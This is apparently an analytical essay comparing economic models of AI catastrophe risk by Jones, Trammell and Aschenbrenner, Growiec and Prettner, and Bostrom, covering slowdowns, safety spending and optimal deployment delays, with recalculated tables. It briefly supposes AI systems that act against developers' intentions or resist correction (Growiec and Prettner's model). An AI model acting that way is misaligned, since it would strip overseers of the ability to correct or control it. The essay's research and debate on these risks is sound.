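The years in the model are years in which AI produces 10 percent growth. If AI currently added only one percentage point, those years would not have begun, and the model would need different inputs. By Jones's rule, 1 percent growth from AI justifies a hazard of at most 0.17 percent a year. A planner who thought the present hazard was higher would stop now instead of waiting 4.5 years.

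A running time also tells the planner nothing about speed. Suppose a country used AI at half intensity, and this halved both growth and the hazard, to 5 percent and 0.5 percent a year. The ratio g/δ would still be 10. With γ = 2 the planner would stop at the same level of consumption, after the same cumulative risk of 4.4 percent, but it would take nine years instead of 4.5. Expected welfare would also be the same, because in this model it depends only on the ratio of growth to hazard:

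EU ∝ (c₀/c)^(δ/g) · u(c)

A slowdown therefore helps Jones's planner only if it lowers the hazard by a larger proportion than it lowers growth. If it halved growth and cut the hazard by three-quarters, the ratio of growth to hazard would rise to 20, and the planner would run AI for 22 years at the slower pace. If the hazard instead stayed at 1 percent a year, the ratio would fall to 5, and the planner would never start.

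## What slowing down and spending on safety do to the risk

A high probability of catastrophe justifies slowing AI down only if slowing lowers that probability. That effect depends on where the danger comes from.

### State risk and step risk

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* uses Bostrom's 2014 distinction between state risk and step risk. State risk builds up with time spent at a given level of technology. For example, a deployed AI system can act against its developers' intentions in any month, so every extra month adds risk. Step risk comes from each advance, such as training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far the technology advances, regardless of how long that takes.

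Suppose an advance takes ten years at full speed. During those years society faces a state hazard of 1 percent a year, and the steps of the advance add a cumulative hazard of 0.10. A cumulative hazard H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H).

| Time taken | State hazard | Step hazard | Total | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 13.9% |
| 10 years | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 18.1% |
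| 20 years | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 25.9% |

Taking twice as long leaves the step risk unchanged and doubles the state risk, so the slower path is more dangerous overall. A pause only postpones the step risk, while the state risk keeps accumulating. A permanent stop avoids the remaining step risk, but if the state risk continues at 1 percent a year, the chance of catastrophe within a century is 63 percent.

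The next table treats each test probability as the risk at full speed. It shows what the risk becomes if the same advance takes twice as long and nothing else changes.

| Risk at full speed | All step risk | Half state, half step | All state risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.75% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 1% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 5% | 7.4% | 9.8% |
| 20% | 20% | 28% | 36% |
| 50% | 50% | 65% | 75% |
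| 95% | 95% | 98.9% | 99.8% |

No entry is lower than the full-speed risk. A slowdown helps only if people use the extra time to make the technology safer, for example through research, testing or better laws. If all the risk is step risk, any improvement is enough. If half of it is state risk, the hazards have to fall by more than a third for the slower path to be safer, and if all of it is state risk, they have to fall by more than half. These thresholds are the same whether the full-speed risk is 1 percent or 95 percent, so the probability affects how much a successful slowdown is worth but not whether a slowdown lowers the risk.

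### Why faster growth can lower the total risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner apply this reasoning to technology as a whole in *Existential Risk and Growth*. The formulas and numbers below come from the December 2024 version of the paper, though the latest revision is from January 2026.

They begin with a world that has no safety policy, where the annual hazard δ depends only on the level of technology, A. Humanity passes through each level once, so the cumulative hazard X is the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all levels:

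X = ∫ δ(A) · (1/Ȧ) dA

Here Ȧ is the speed of progress. Faster progress makes 1/Ȧ smaller, so X falls, even if the next level of technology is more dangerous than today's. People reach that level sooner, but they also spend less time at it.

The argument holds only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero. If it doesn't, X is infinite and a catastrophe is certain eventually, so speeding up can't make one more likely. Stopping progress also makes a catastrophe certain if today's technology carries any hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The yearly hazard may have been lower then, but humanity would live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if such shocks kept recurring, one of the standoffs would probably end in disaster.

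Nothing so far explains why advanced technology should become safe. Their explanation is that people buy more safety as they get richer. In the second version of the model, A is also the most that people could consume, and society consumes only a share x of it:

C = A · x

δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β

Society gives up the remaining share, 1 − x, for safety, either by spending it on services such as pandemic detection or by banning profitable but dangerous kinds of production. The constant δ̄ sets the overall scale of the hazard. If technology advances by 1 percent and x stays the same, the hazard rises by about α percent. If x falls by 1 percent, the hazard falls by about β percent. β is assumed to be larger than α, so a society that kept its consumption constant and put all its new capacity into safety could bring the hazard down. β is also assumed to be above 1, which gives safety spending diminishing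 returns.

Once the planner starts giving up consumption for safety, the best choice is the point where 1 percent more consumption is worth exactly what the added danger costs. Rearranging their condition gives the hazard the planner accepts:

δ = C^(1−γ) / (β · v)

Here v is the expected discounted welfare of humanity's future. If γ is above 1, extra consumption loses value quickly as people get richer, while v rises towards a ceiling, so the planner accepts a lower and lower hazard. With γ = 1.5 and v near its ceiling, a fourfold rise in consumption halves the accepted hazard.

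In a poor society the planner spends nothing on safety, and the hazard rises as technology advances. Later the planner starts spending on safety, and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed that inequality rises and then falls as countries develop.

Their illustration starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and uses γ = 1.5, 2 percent growth and a 2 percent discount rate. They choose the other values so that the hazard is about 0.1 percent a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years. In this illustration, humanity has about a 65 percent chance, from today, of never suffering such a catastrophe.

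Safety is very expensive in this illustration. In the long run, the hazard falls by only 0.4 percent a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. Yet after the peak, the share of potential consumption that people keep shrinks by at least 1.2 percent a year. A century after the peak, they consume less than a third of what they could, though they are still richer than before.

### How much a change of speed matters

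Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that a sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, because it would remove ten years of hazard. A ten-year standstill at today's level of technology would lower that chance by about 0.6 points. Halving growth forever, from 2 to 1 percent a year, would at least double the remaining cumulative hazard and reduce the chance of survival from 65 percent to 42 percent or less.

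A temporary delay therefore adds little risk in this model compared with most published estimates of the risk from AI. Suppose AI carries a one-time risk of its own, and society can either deploy it now or hold technology at today's level for ten years first. The delay adds 1 percent to the cumulative hazard. The table shows how much of AI's own risk the delay must remove for humanity's overall chance of survival to be the same as with immediate deployment.

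| AI's one-time risk if deployed now | Share of that risk the delay must remove |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | Impossible, even if it removes all of it |
| 1% | Nearly all |
| 5% | 19% |
| 20% | 4% |
| 50% | 1% |
| 95% | 0.05% |

The comparison counts only survival and ignores the growth and longer lives that people lose by waiting. It also depends on the hazard of 0.1 percent a year, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose to match an often-cited assumption by the economist Nicholas Stern. If the hazard were ten times smaller, a delay would need to remove only a tenth of a 1 percent risk.

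Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe from AI at 20 percent can accept the whole argument about state risk and still favour a ten-year delay. At a risk of 0.5 percent, the same delay causes more deaths than it could prevent.

### What the result needs and where it fails

The first requirement is a curvature γ above 1. If γ = 1, the hazard falls too slowly for humanity to survive forever. If γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level, and faster progress can shorten humanity's expected lifespan by reaching that level sooner.

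Safety also has to speed up when technology does. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the hazard is A/(1+t)², so safety improves on a fixed schedule however fast technology, A, grows. If technology grows as (1+t)^0.5, the cumulative hazard is 2 and humanity has a 14 percent chance of surviving. If it grows as (1+t)^1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and a catastrophe is certain. Many supporters of an AI slowdown seem to fear something similar, that AI capabilities will accelerate while laws and safety research continue at their usual pace.

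The planner in the model also chooses the best safety policy at every moment. Real governments and companies may not, and the 2024 abstract makes an exception for "sufficiently extreme policy failures". The AI that resists correction in Growiec and Prettner's model is an extreme case, because people can no longer spend on safety once it makes the main decisions.

Spending also has to be able to reduce the danger. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that the 2020 version of the model made consumption the source of the risk, while the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their current model withstands his criticism, and in it technology does raise the hazard directly. But the hazard still falls only if β is larger than α, so giving up consumption must reduce danger faster than new technology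 creates it. They assume this because catastrophe is otherwise unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero, which is a reason to hope the assumption is true but no evidence for it.

The last requirement is that most of the risk is state risk. To include step risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard depend on the speed of progress as well:

δ = δ̄ · A^α · Ȧ^ζ · x^β

If safety policy stays the same, doubling the speed of progress multiplies the total risk of a given advance by 2^(ζ−1). With ζ = 0, all the risk is state risk, and doubling the speed halves it. With ζ = 1, speed makes no difference, as in Jones's Russian roulette model, where each discovery's chance of causing disaster doesn't depend on when it is made. With ζ = 2, doubling the speed doubles the risk, for instance because researchers have no time to learn from one dangerous system before they build the next. Trammell and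 Aschenbrenner find that a good safety policy widens the range of cases where faster progress is safer, at least in the model they examine.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner put the conclusion more carefully in the December 2025 abstract, writing that the growth rate that minimises risk "is typically positive and may easily be high". Growing faster both raises consumption and lowers the risk up to that rate, beyond which consumption and safety trade off again. The abstract doesn't give a figure for the rate, so it doesn't settle whether AI is now moving too fast.

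### Spending on safety instead of slowing down

If money can reduce the risk directly, society may not need to slow down. In his 2025 paper on spending, Jones assumes that people will develop AI and asks how much they should spend on making it safe.

Jones starts with Covid-19, which killed about 0.3 percent of the people it infected. Americans responded by cutting back economic activity, which cost nearly 4 percent of GDP. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large, so a similar effort might be worthwhile. He admits that the comparison is limited, because the pandemic was short and few people think 4 percent was the ideal amount.

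In his model, a one-time extinction risk arrives after T years, and until then people can spend part of their income on reducing it. If they spend x, the risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)·δ₀ + φ·δ₀·e^(−αx)

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α measures how well the spending works (this α has nothing to do with the one in the hazard formula above). Jones sets α through a more intuitive number, ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that a whole year's GDP would eliminate.

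The baseline assumes a 1 percent risk of catastrophe that arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The curvature of utility is 2. A life is worth $10 million, or 180 years of average consumption, and the welfare of future generations gets no weight. Under these assumptions, the optimal policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent. The table shows how this result changes when one assumption is different.

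| Change from the baseline | Share of GDP spent each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
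| Risk arrives after 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

More effective safety spending can mean a smaller budget. If spending a year's GDP would eliminate 80 percent of the removable risk instead of 50 percent, the best share of GDP to spend on safety falls from 15.8 to 12.5 percent, because less money is needed.

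Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs and initial risks between 0 and 2 percent. On average the best share was 8.1 percent of GDP, and in a third of the runs it was zero. When he raised the upper limit for the risk to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent. His condition for spending nothing is approximately

ξ · T · (value of the lives that money could save) < 1

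with the value of the lives measured in years of GDP per person. In the baseline it is 0.6, so the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1. A risk of 0.1 percent would bring it down to 0.3, and the best budget would be zero.

### A problem with Jones's figures

The baseline planner spends more on safety than the benefit Jones calculates would justify. The planner spends 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years, or about 1.6 years of GDP in total, to eliminate two-thirds of the removable risk. Jones calculates that eliminating all of that risk is worth only 0.6 years of GDP.

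The cause appears to be the length of the period. His formula reproduces every share in the table, but only if it charges people for one year of spending while crediting them with the safety that ten years of spending buys. Once the formula charges for all ten years, T drops out of the condition for spending nothing, which becomes

ξ · (value of the lives that money could save) < 1

In the baseline the left side is 0.3, so the best budget is zero. Spending a whole year's GDP would cut the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, saving lives worth only about 0.3 years of GDP.

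With a ten-year period, each spending share that Jones published is optimal for a risk ten times as high as he stated. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP, for example, is optimal for a 10 percent risk instead of the 1 percent he gave. The next table applies his formula to the test probabilities, first as published and then with all ten years of cost.

| Initial risk | Published formula | All ten years of cost | All ten years of cost, one future generation counts |
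|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 | 2.7% |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% | 20% |
| 20% | 46% | 23% | 34% |
| 50% | 55% | 33% | 43% |
| 95% | 60% | 39% | 49% |

With the full cost included, spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4 percent, or 0.8 percent if one future generation counts. This threshold depends heavily on how effective the spending is. It is about 1 percent if spending a year's GDP would eliminate 80 percent of the removable risk, and about 7 percent if it would eliminate only 20 percent. The simulation averages come from the same formula, so they are too high as well.

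Jones presented the same calibration and averages in July 2025. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), the book chapter based on the working paper, still concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. The corrected baseline easily supports that conclusion if the risk is 5 percent or more, but not at a 1 percent risk, unless the model also values the welfare of future generations or spending reduces risk more effectively than he assumes.

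The formula gives the first dollars spent on safety no special advantage, but they may well reduce risk more than later ones, because society has hardly begun to spend. Toby Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, a figure that Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a great underestimate of all the relevant effort. A simpler test, which needs no formula for effectiveness, is to compare a programme's cost with the value of the lives it is expected to save. With Jones's value of life, a programme that costs 1 percent of one year's GDP is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than about 0.008 percentage points. This threshold is the same whatever the initial risk, but a programme has less risk to remove when the initial risk is small.

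There isn't enough evidence on how well safety spending works to settle how much to spend. Jones ends his slides by asking what evidence exists, and in a January 2026 interview with Gilson (2026) he said he could not give an exact figure for the right amount. Other work supports the direction of his result. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies much more government spending against catastrophes, even without considering the distant future.

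### What Growiec and Prettner's planner would pay

Growiec and Prettner conclude that, at their preferred curvature, the planner would pay "high amounts" to eliminate the risk. They find a "remarkable willingness to pay" even when welfare has no ceiling and the planner accepts large risks for growth. They infer that the world is investing far too little in AI safety.

The table gives the largest share of consumption the planner would give up every year, forever, to eliminate a one-time risk of immediate extinction. It uses their welfare formula with 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate.

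| Assumptions | Risk 0.5% | Risk 1% | Risk 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 1.5, a year of life worth 432 years of consumption (their baseline) | 98% | 99.5% | Over 99.9% |
| θ = 1.5, a year of life worth 6 years of consumption | 20% | 34% | 78% |
| θ = 1, consumption at 47,000 times subsistence | 10% | 19% | 65% |

The baseline payments are implausibly high because the calibration uses an extreme value of life. This planner would never actually pay more than about 95 percent, since refusing AI and keeping ordinary growth would then be better. The payments are still large with Jones's value of life, partly because consumption grows by 30 percent a year, so someone who gives up a third of it returns to the old level within a year and a half.

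These payments can't serve as a safety budget because they are the most the planner would give for complete safety, and Growiec and Prettner leave open whether anyone can align such an AI at all. If giving up a third of consumption removed only half of a 1 percent risk, the planner should refuse.

### Checking a slowdown recommendation

Whether slowing down reduces the risk depends on the kind of risk assumed. The one-time risks in Jones's second model and in Growiec and Prettner's cutoffs are step risks. Slower growth after deployment does not reduce them, and waiting before deployment makes AI safer only if safety improves in the meantime. A fixed hazard for every year of use is a state risk, and rolling out the same technology more slowly adds to the total risk. A recommendation to go slowly must therefore rest on an assumption about how fast safety improves with time. That assumption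 often matters more than the probability of catastrophe, and it also determines how long to wait.

Spending on safety might achieve the same reduction in risk without the delay. In the baseline of Jones's deploy-or-refuse model, postponing an AI that is sure to succeed by one year costs each person about 0.65 years of today's consumption, roughly the same as a safety programme that takes 6.5 percent of consumption for ten years. If AI would also halve death rates, the year's delay costs about 3 years of consumption, which makes spending more attractive relative to delay. The cost of delay falls as the risk from AI rises, because everyone is sure to live through the year of waiting.

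Money and time are not perfect substitutes, though. Some safety research may need years of experience with working systems, which no budget can speed up. Spending on safety can also slow AI development, as in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, where safety and capability research compete for the same computing power.

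## How long to wait while safety improves

If an AI gets safer while its deployment is delayed, the planner can deploy it later instead of deploying it today or refusing it forever. The best delay depends on the current probability of catastrophe, how fast that probability falls, and what people lose by waiting.

### Waiting for the sake of humanity's survival

The simplest version of the problem counts only humanity's chance of survival. Bostrom, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, traces it to a 2021 model by Binder. Until someone deploys the AI, humanity faces a background hazard δ of extinction from other causes, such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics. Successful AI removes that hazard, but deploying it carries a one-time risk P, which safety research cuts at a proportional rate k. If the planner deploys after t years, the chance of surviving both dangers is

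e^(−δt) · (1 − P(t))

Waiting another year raises the chance that deployment goes well by a proportion kP/(1 − P), but it also exposes humanity to another year of the hazard δ. The planner waits while the gain is larger than the added danger, and deploys when the risk has fallen to

P* = δ/(δ + k)

If safety research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, k is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. The planner then deploys once the risk falls to 0.9 percent if the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year, or to 8.7 percent if the hazard is 1 percent a year.

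If the risk today is P₀, the delay is

ln(P₀/P*) / k

Each doubling of P₀ therefore adds the same number of years to the wait, 6.6 if safety progress cuts the risk by 10 percent a year. Someone who raises their estimate from 2 to 4 percent should add as much time as someone who raises it from 40 to 80 percent.

The rule assumes that AI would end the other dangers. If AI left those dangers in place, waiting would not lower the chance of survival, and the planner would never deploy.

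### Waiting for the sake of people alive today

Ordinary death is a much larger hazard than extinction. A person with 40 years left to live on average has a death rate of 2.5 percent a year. With the same assumptions about the AI, counting that person's survival instead of humanity's replaces 0.1 percent with 2.5 percent in the formula and raises the acceptable risk from 0.9 to 19 percent.

Bostrom's person-affecting model is a more careful version of that substitution. He assumes a death rate m₀ of 1/40 before AI and m₁ of 1/1,400 after a successful deployment. With a discount rate ρ, the expected remaining life of someone alive today, if deployment comes after t years, is

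E(t) = [1 − e^(−(m₀+ρ)t)] / (m₀+ρ) + e^(−(m₀+ρ)t) · (1 − P(t)) / (m₁+ρ)

The first term is the life people have before deployment. The second is the long life they get afterwards, but only if they survive until deployment and it goes well.

Another year of waiting has two benefits. People live through that year, which is worth 1, and the lower risk is worth kP/(m₁+ρ). The cost is (m₀+ρ)(1 − P)/(m₁+ρ), because some people die before deployment and the rest get their long lives later. Setting the benefits equal to the cost gives

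P* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + ρ + k)

With 10 percent progress and no discounting, P* is 0.0243/0.1304, or 18.6 percent. At that probability, waiting another year loses 28.5 years of expected life and gains the same amount, 27.5 years from the lower risk plus the year spent waiting.

The delay formula is the same as before. If the risk today is 5 percent, it is already below P*, so the best choice is to deploy immediately. If the risk is 20 percent, the best delay is 8 months, and at 50 percent it is 9.4 years. Discounting at 3 percent lowers P* to 15.1 percent, and the delays for the same three risks become zero, 2.6 years and 11.3 years.

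If safety research achieves nothing (k = 0), the formula gives the same cutoffs as Bostrom's choice between launching now and never launching, which are 97.1 percent without discounting and 44 percent with it. Safety progress of 10 percent a year lowers the undiscounted cutoff to 18.6 percent. So anyone who uses the 97 percent figure to argue for deploying soon is assuming that waiting would not make AI any safer.

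### Delays by probability and rate of progress

The next table gives the best delay without discounting. Most entries are Bostrom's, but those for a 0.5 percent risk are calculated from his formula.

| Safety progress per year | Deploy when risk is below | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | Now | Now | Now | Now | Now | Now |
| 0.1% | 93.4% | Now | Now | Now | Now | Now | 16.9 years |
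| 1% | 69.3% | Now | Now | Now | Now | Now | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | Now | Now | Now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | Now | Now | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | Now | Now | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

With a 3 percent discount rate, the delays are longer and some become permanent.

| Safety progress per year | Deploy when risk is below | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
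|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2% | Now | Now | Now | Now | Never | Never |
| 0.1% | 43.4% | Now | Now | Now | Now | 142 years | 784 years |
| 1% | 37.3% | Now | Now | Now | Now | 29 years | 93 years |
| 10% | 15.1% | Now | Now | Now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 17.4 years |
| 50% | 3.2% | Now | Now | 7.5 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | Now | Now | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

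Without discounting, the model's answer is "never" only when the risk is above 97.1 percent, so Bostrom's published table shows "never" at a 99 percent risk with no safety progress. The delays of 142 and 784 years also amount to "never", because the model counts only people alive today. At a death rate of 2.5 percent a year, about 3 percent of them would still be alive after 142 years, and about 25 of the world's 8 billion people after 784 years.

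Bostrom's undiscounted table wrongly gives a wait of 14.3 years for a 95 percent risk with 1 percent progress, but his formula gives 31.4 years. A reader who recoded the model reported the same error in a comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The correct entry for an 80 percent risk is also 14.3 years, so Bostrom probably copied it into the neighbouring cell by mistake. The error doesn't affect the results at lower probabilities.

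The optimal delay is longest when safety progress is moderate or slow. If research makes AI safe quickly, the wait is soon over, and if research barely helps, waiting gains little. Without discounting, each test probability therefore has a maximum optimal delay at any rate of safety progress. These limits are calculated from Bostrom's formula for a constant rate of progress.

| Risk today | Longest optimal delay, no discounting | Longest optimal delay, 3% discount rate |
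|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 1% | 8 weeks | 8 weeks |
| 5% | 9 months | 9 months |
| 20% | 3.3 years | 3.7 years |
| 50% | 9.6 years | No limit |
| 95% | 32 years | No limit |

In this model, a 5 percent risk of catastrophe justifies a delay of at most about nine months, whatever one assumes about safety research. At 50 percent, with a 3 percent discount rate, the justified delay can range from about a year to never deploying, depending on those assumptions.

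### Better lives and aversion to risk

Bostrom also considers cases where life after AI is better as well as longer. With 10 percent safety progress and a 3 percent discount rate, a risk of 50 percent justifies a delay of 11.3 years if life is equally good afterwards, 6.7 years if it is twice as good and 4.1 years if it is ten times as good. Even if life afterwards were infinitely good, a delay of 3.6 years would be justified, because safer deployment makes people more likely to reach it.

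Discounting lengthens the delay when AI would make life longer without making it better, but it can shorten the delay when AI would also make life much better. If life becomes ten times as good, a 50 percent risk of catastrophe justifies waiting 9.1 years without discounting and 4.1 years at a 3 percent discount rate, because an impatient person doesn't want to put off the better life.

In the versions where each additional year of life is worth less than the one before, Bostrom sets the curvature at 0.26, based on studies in health economics. A person with that curvature accepts an even chance of dying at once only if success makes their remaining life at least 2.6 times as long. If life after AI is twice as good, this curvature raises the optimal delay from 6.7 to 8.4 years when the initial risk is 50 percent, and from zero to 1.1 years when it is 20 percent. The risk at deployment is still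 about 21 percent in the first case and 18 percent in the second.

### Who the model leaves out

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, objects to Bostrom's exclusive focus on people alive today. He finds it especially odd because Bostrom's earlier work helped to found longtermism, the view that the interests of distant generations should weigh heavily in decisions now. Bostrom states the restriction openly, but Häggström thinks this lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions that other people will still draw from Bostrom's paper.

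The restriction greatly changes the delay. Every row of the next table assumes 10 percent safety progress a year. The rows for Jones come from adding a delay to his deploy-or-refuse model, in which future generations count.

| What the planner counts | Deploy when risk is below | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's survival, with a 0.1% yearly background hazard | 0.9% | Now | 7 months | 16 years | 29 years | 38 years | 44 years |
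| Jones's baseline | 1.6%, falling over time | Now | Now | 14 years | 30 years | 41 years | 48 years |
| Jones's baseline, AI halves death rates | 5.2%, falling over time | Now | Now | Now | 13 years | 22 years | 29 years |
| Existing people, 3% discount rate | 15.1% | Now | Now | Now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 17.4 years |
| Existing people, no discounting | 18.6% | Now | Now | Now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |

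If the assumed risk of catastrophe is 20 percent, the optimal delay ranges from 8 months to 30 years. At 0.5 percent, deploying now is optimal in every row. The longest delays are less reliable than the short ones because they depend on safety research removing a tenth of the remaining risk every year for decades.

At a 4 percent risk of catastrophe, Jones's baseline planner prefers deploying now to never deploying. But if safety improves by 10 percent a year, waiting 11 years is better than either.

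Even a small concern for later generations lengthens the delay considerably. The reader who found the error in Bostrom's table calculated how long people would wait if they gave up 10 percent of their own life expectancy to make AI safer for people born later. With an initial risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the delay rose from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from about 1,120 to 1,008 years, a fairly small loss for existing people. By the model's formula, the risk of extinction at deployment fell by two-thirds, from 18.6 to 6.3 percent.

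Bostrom replied to similar objections in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He does not think the person-affecting view is the whole truth, but he thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth working out. He also argues that governments come closer to serving their existing citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live. One critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction. The table supports that answer, since the 10 percent sacrifice adds a decade to the delay even though it gives future people far less than equal weight.

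Häggström's second complaint is that the model ignores what people want. He expects that an average person would refuse a thousand-year life if it came with a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe. Bostrom does consider people's concern for their relatives, but he argues that it roughly cancels out because people love both their children, who gain from a longer wait, and their parents, who gain from a shorter one. That argument covers only relatives who are already alive, though, and leaves out the wish for humanity to continue.

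Häggström also wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone deploys superintelligence. The formula does not include consent. When a reader raised a related point, Bostrom replied that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but can still use an analysis of the odds. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but the comparison counts against deploying without consent, because surgeons need consent from each patient and deploying superintelligence would be like operating on everybody.

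Jones's objection to his own planner, which concerned a tenth of people dying, applies here too. In a footnote, Bostrom allows P to stand for the expected fraction of people who die when superintelligence arrives. In the undiscounted model, deploying at an 18.6 percent risk is then exactly as good as a plan most people would find monstrous, one that certainly kills 18.6 percent of humanity, about 1.5 billion people, and gives everyone else very long lives.

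Bostrom replies that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers are identical, and that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. He adds that his simplest model shows only which choice raises life expectancy, not that the risk is acceptable. This limit matters for the later models too, since they rank deployment dates by the life people can expect.

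### Pausing once the technology exists

Safety may not improve at a constant rate. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* divides the wait into two phases, before and after artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Bostrom deliberately defines AGI loosely, but in the model it means an AI that people could deploy at full scale. Before AGI, researchers can study only weaker systems. Afterwards, they can test the AGI itself and use it to help with the research, so he assumes that safety improves rapidly at first but soon slows down.

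In one of Bostrom's eight scenarios, AGI arrives in five years, and safety research removes 10 percent of the risk each year until then. After AGI arrives, the yearly rate is 70 percent for 0.3 years, 25 percent for the next year, 10 percent for five more years and 2 percent from then on. The discount rate is 3 percent, life after AI is twice as good, and people are risk-averse. Bostrom first finds the best pause after AGI arrives, and then also lets the planner bring AGI's arrival forward.

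| Risk if people deployed AGI today | Best pause after AGI arrives in 5 years | Best deployment date if the planner can speed up AGI, compared with deploying in 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 5.0 years earlier |
| 5% | 1.5 months | 4.7 years earlier |
| 20% | 3.6 months | 3.7 years earlier |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 11 months earlier |
| 80% | 3.0 years | 3.0 years later |
| 95% | 4.5 years | 4.5 years later |

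In Bostrom's model, the best policy changes from speeding up AGI to slowing it down when the assumed probability of catastrophe is somewhere between 50 and 80 percent. At 20 percent, the planner would build AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and then deploy it. The risk at deployment would be about 10.5 percent, compared with 8.2 percent if AGI arrived on schedule and the pause lasted 3.6 months. The planner accepts the extra risk in order to deploy four years sooner. When AGI is 20 years away, the planner speeds it up at every probability Bostrom tries, including 99 percent.

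Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A pause plausibly does more good when researchers can study the actual system, but he assumes the numbers for this effect rather than estimating them from evidence. Many of the pauses in his scenarios last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years because the assumed rate of safety progress drops at those points.

The assumed burst is also why the advice at 50 percent is to speed up. In his earlier model, which makes the same assumptions except that safety improves by a steady 10 percent a year, a planner who puts the risk at 50 percent waits 8.4 years, or 3.4 years after AGI would arrive. At 20 percent, the planner waits 1.1 years and would still want AGI sooner than it would arrive. Without the burst, the advice changes from speeding up to slowing down somewhere between 20 and 50 percent, a range that includes many more of the published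 estimates.

Speeding up may also reduce safety in a way the model leaves out. The model assumes that skipping the five years before AGI loses only five years of ordinary safety progress and leaves the burst of progress after AGI just as large. If researchers need those years to develop the tools they will use on the finished system, skipping them would shrink the burst too.

Bostrom warns that pauses can go wrong in practice. One that comes too early may use up the public's willingness to pause when it matters. Computing hardware may keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances explosively afterwards. A temporary pause may become permanent, for example because people keep putting off a frightening decision, or because the people in charge are always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting.

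The chance that a pause becomes permanent matters far more when the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent than when it is 50 percent. In the undiscounted model with 10 percent progress, the 8-month delay at a 20 percent risk adds only 0.8 years to a life expectancy of 1,120 years, and a chance of about one in a thousand that the delay became permanent would cancel that gain. At a 50 percent risk, the 9.4-year delay adds 210 years and is worth starting unless the chance that it becomes permanent is above 24 percent. With a 3 percent discount rate, even a permanent pause is better than deploying immediately at a 50 percent risk.

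### Longer lives without superintelligence

In Bostrom's model, waiting is harmful mostly because people die in the meantime, so the harm depends on how long they would live without AI. The table uses 10 percent progress and no discounting.

| Remaining life expectancy without AI | Deploy when risk is below | 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 48.3% | Now | Now | 4 months | 6.4 years |
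| 40 years (Bostrom's average) | 18.6% | Now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 60 years | 13.1% | Now | 4.0 years | 12.7 years | 18.8 years |
| 80 years | 10.0% | Now | 6.6 years | 15.3 years | 21.4 years |

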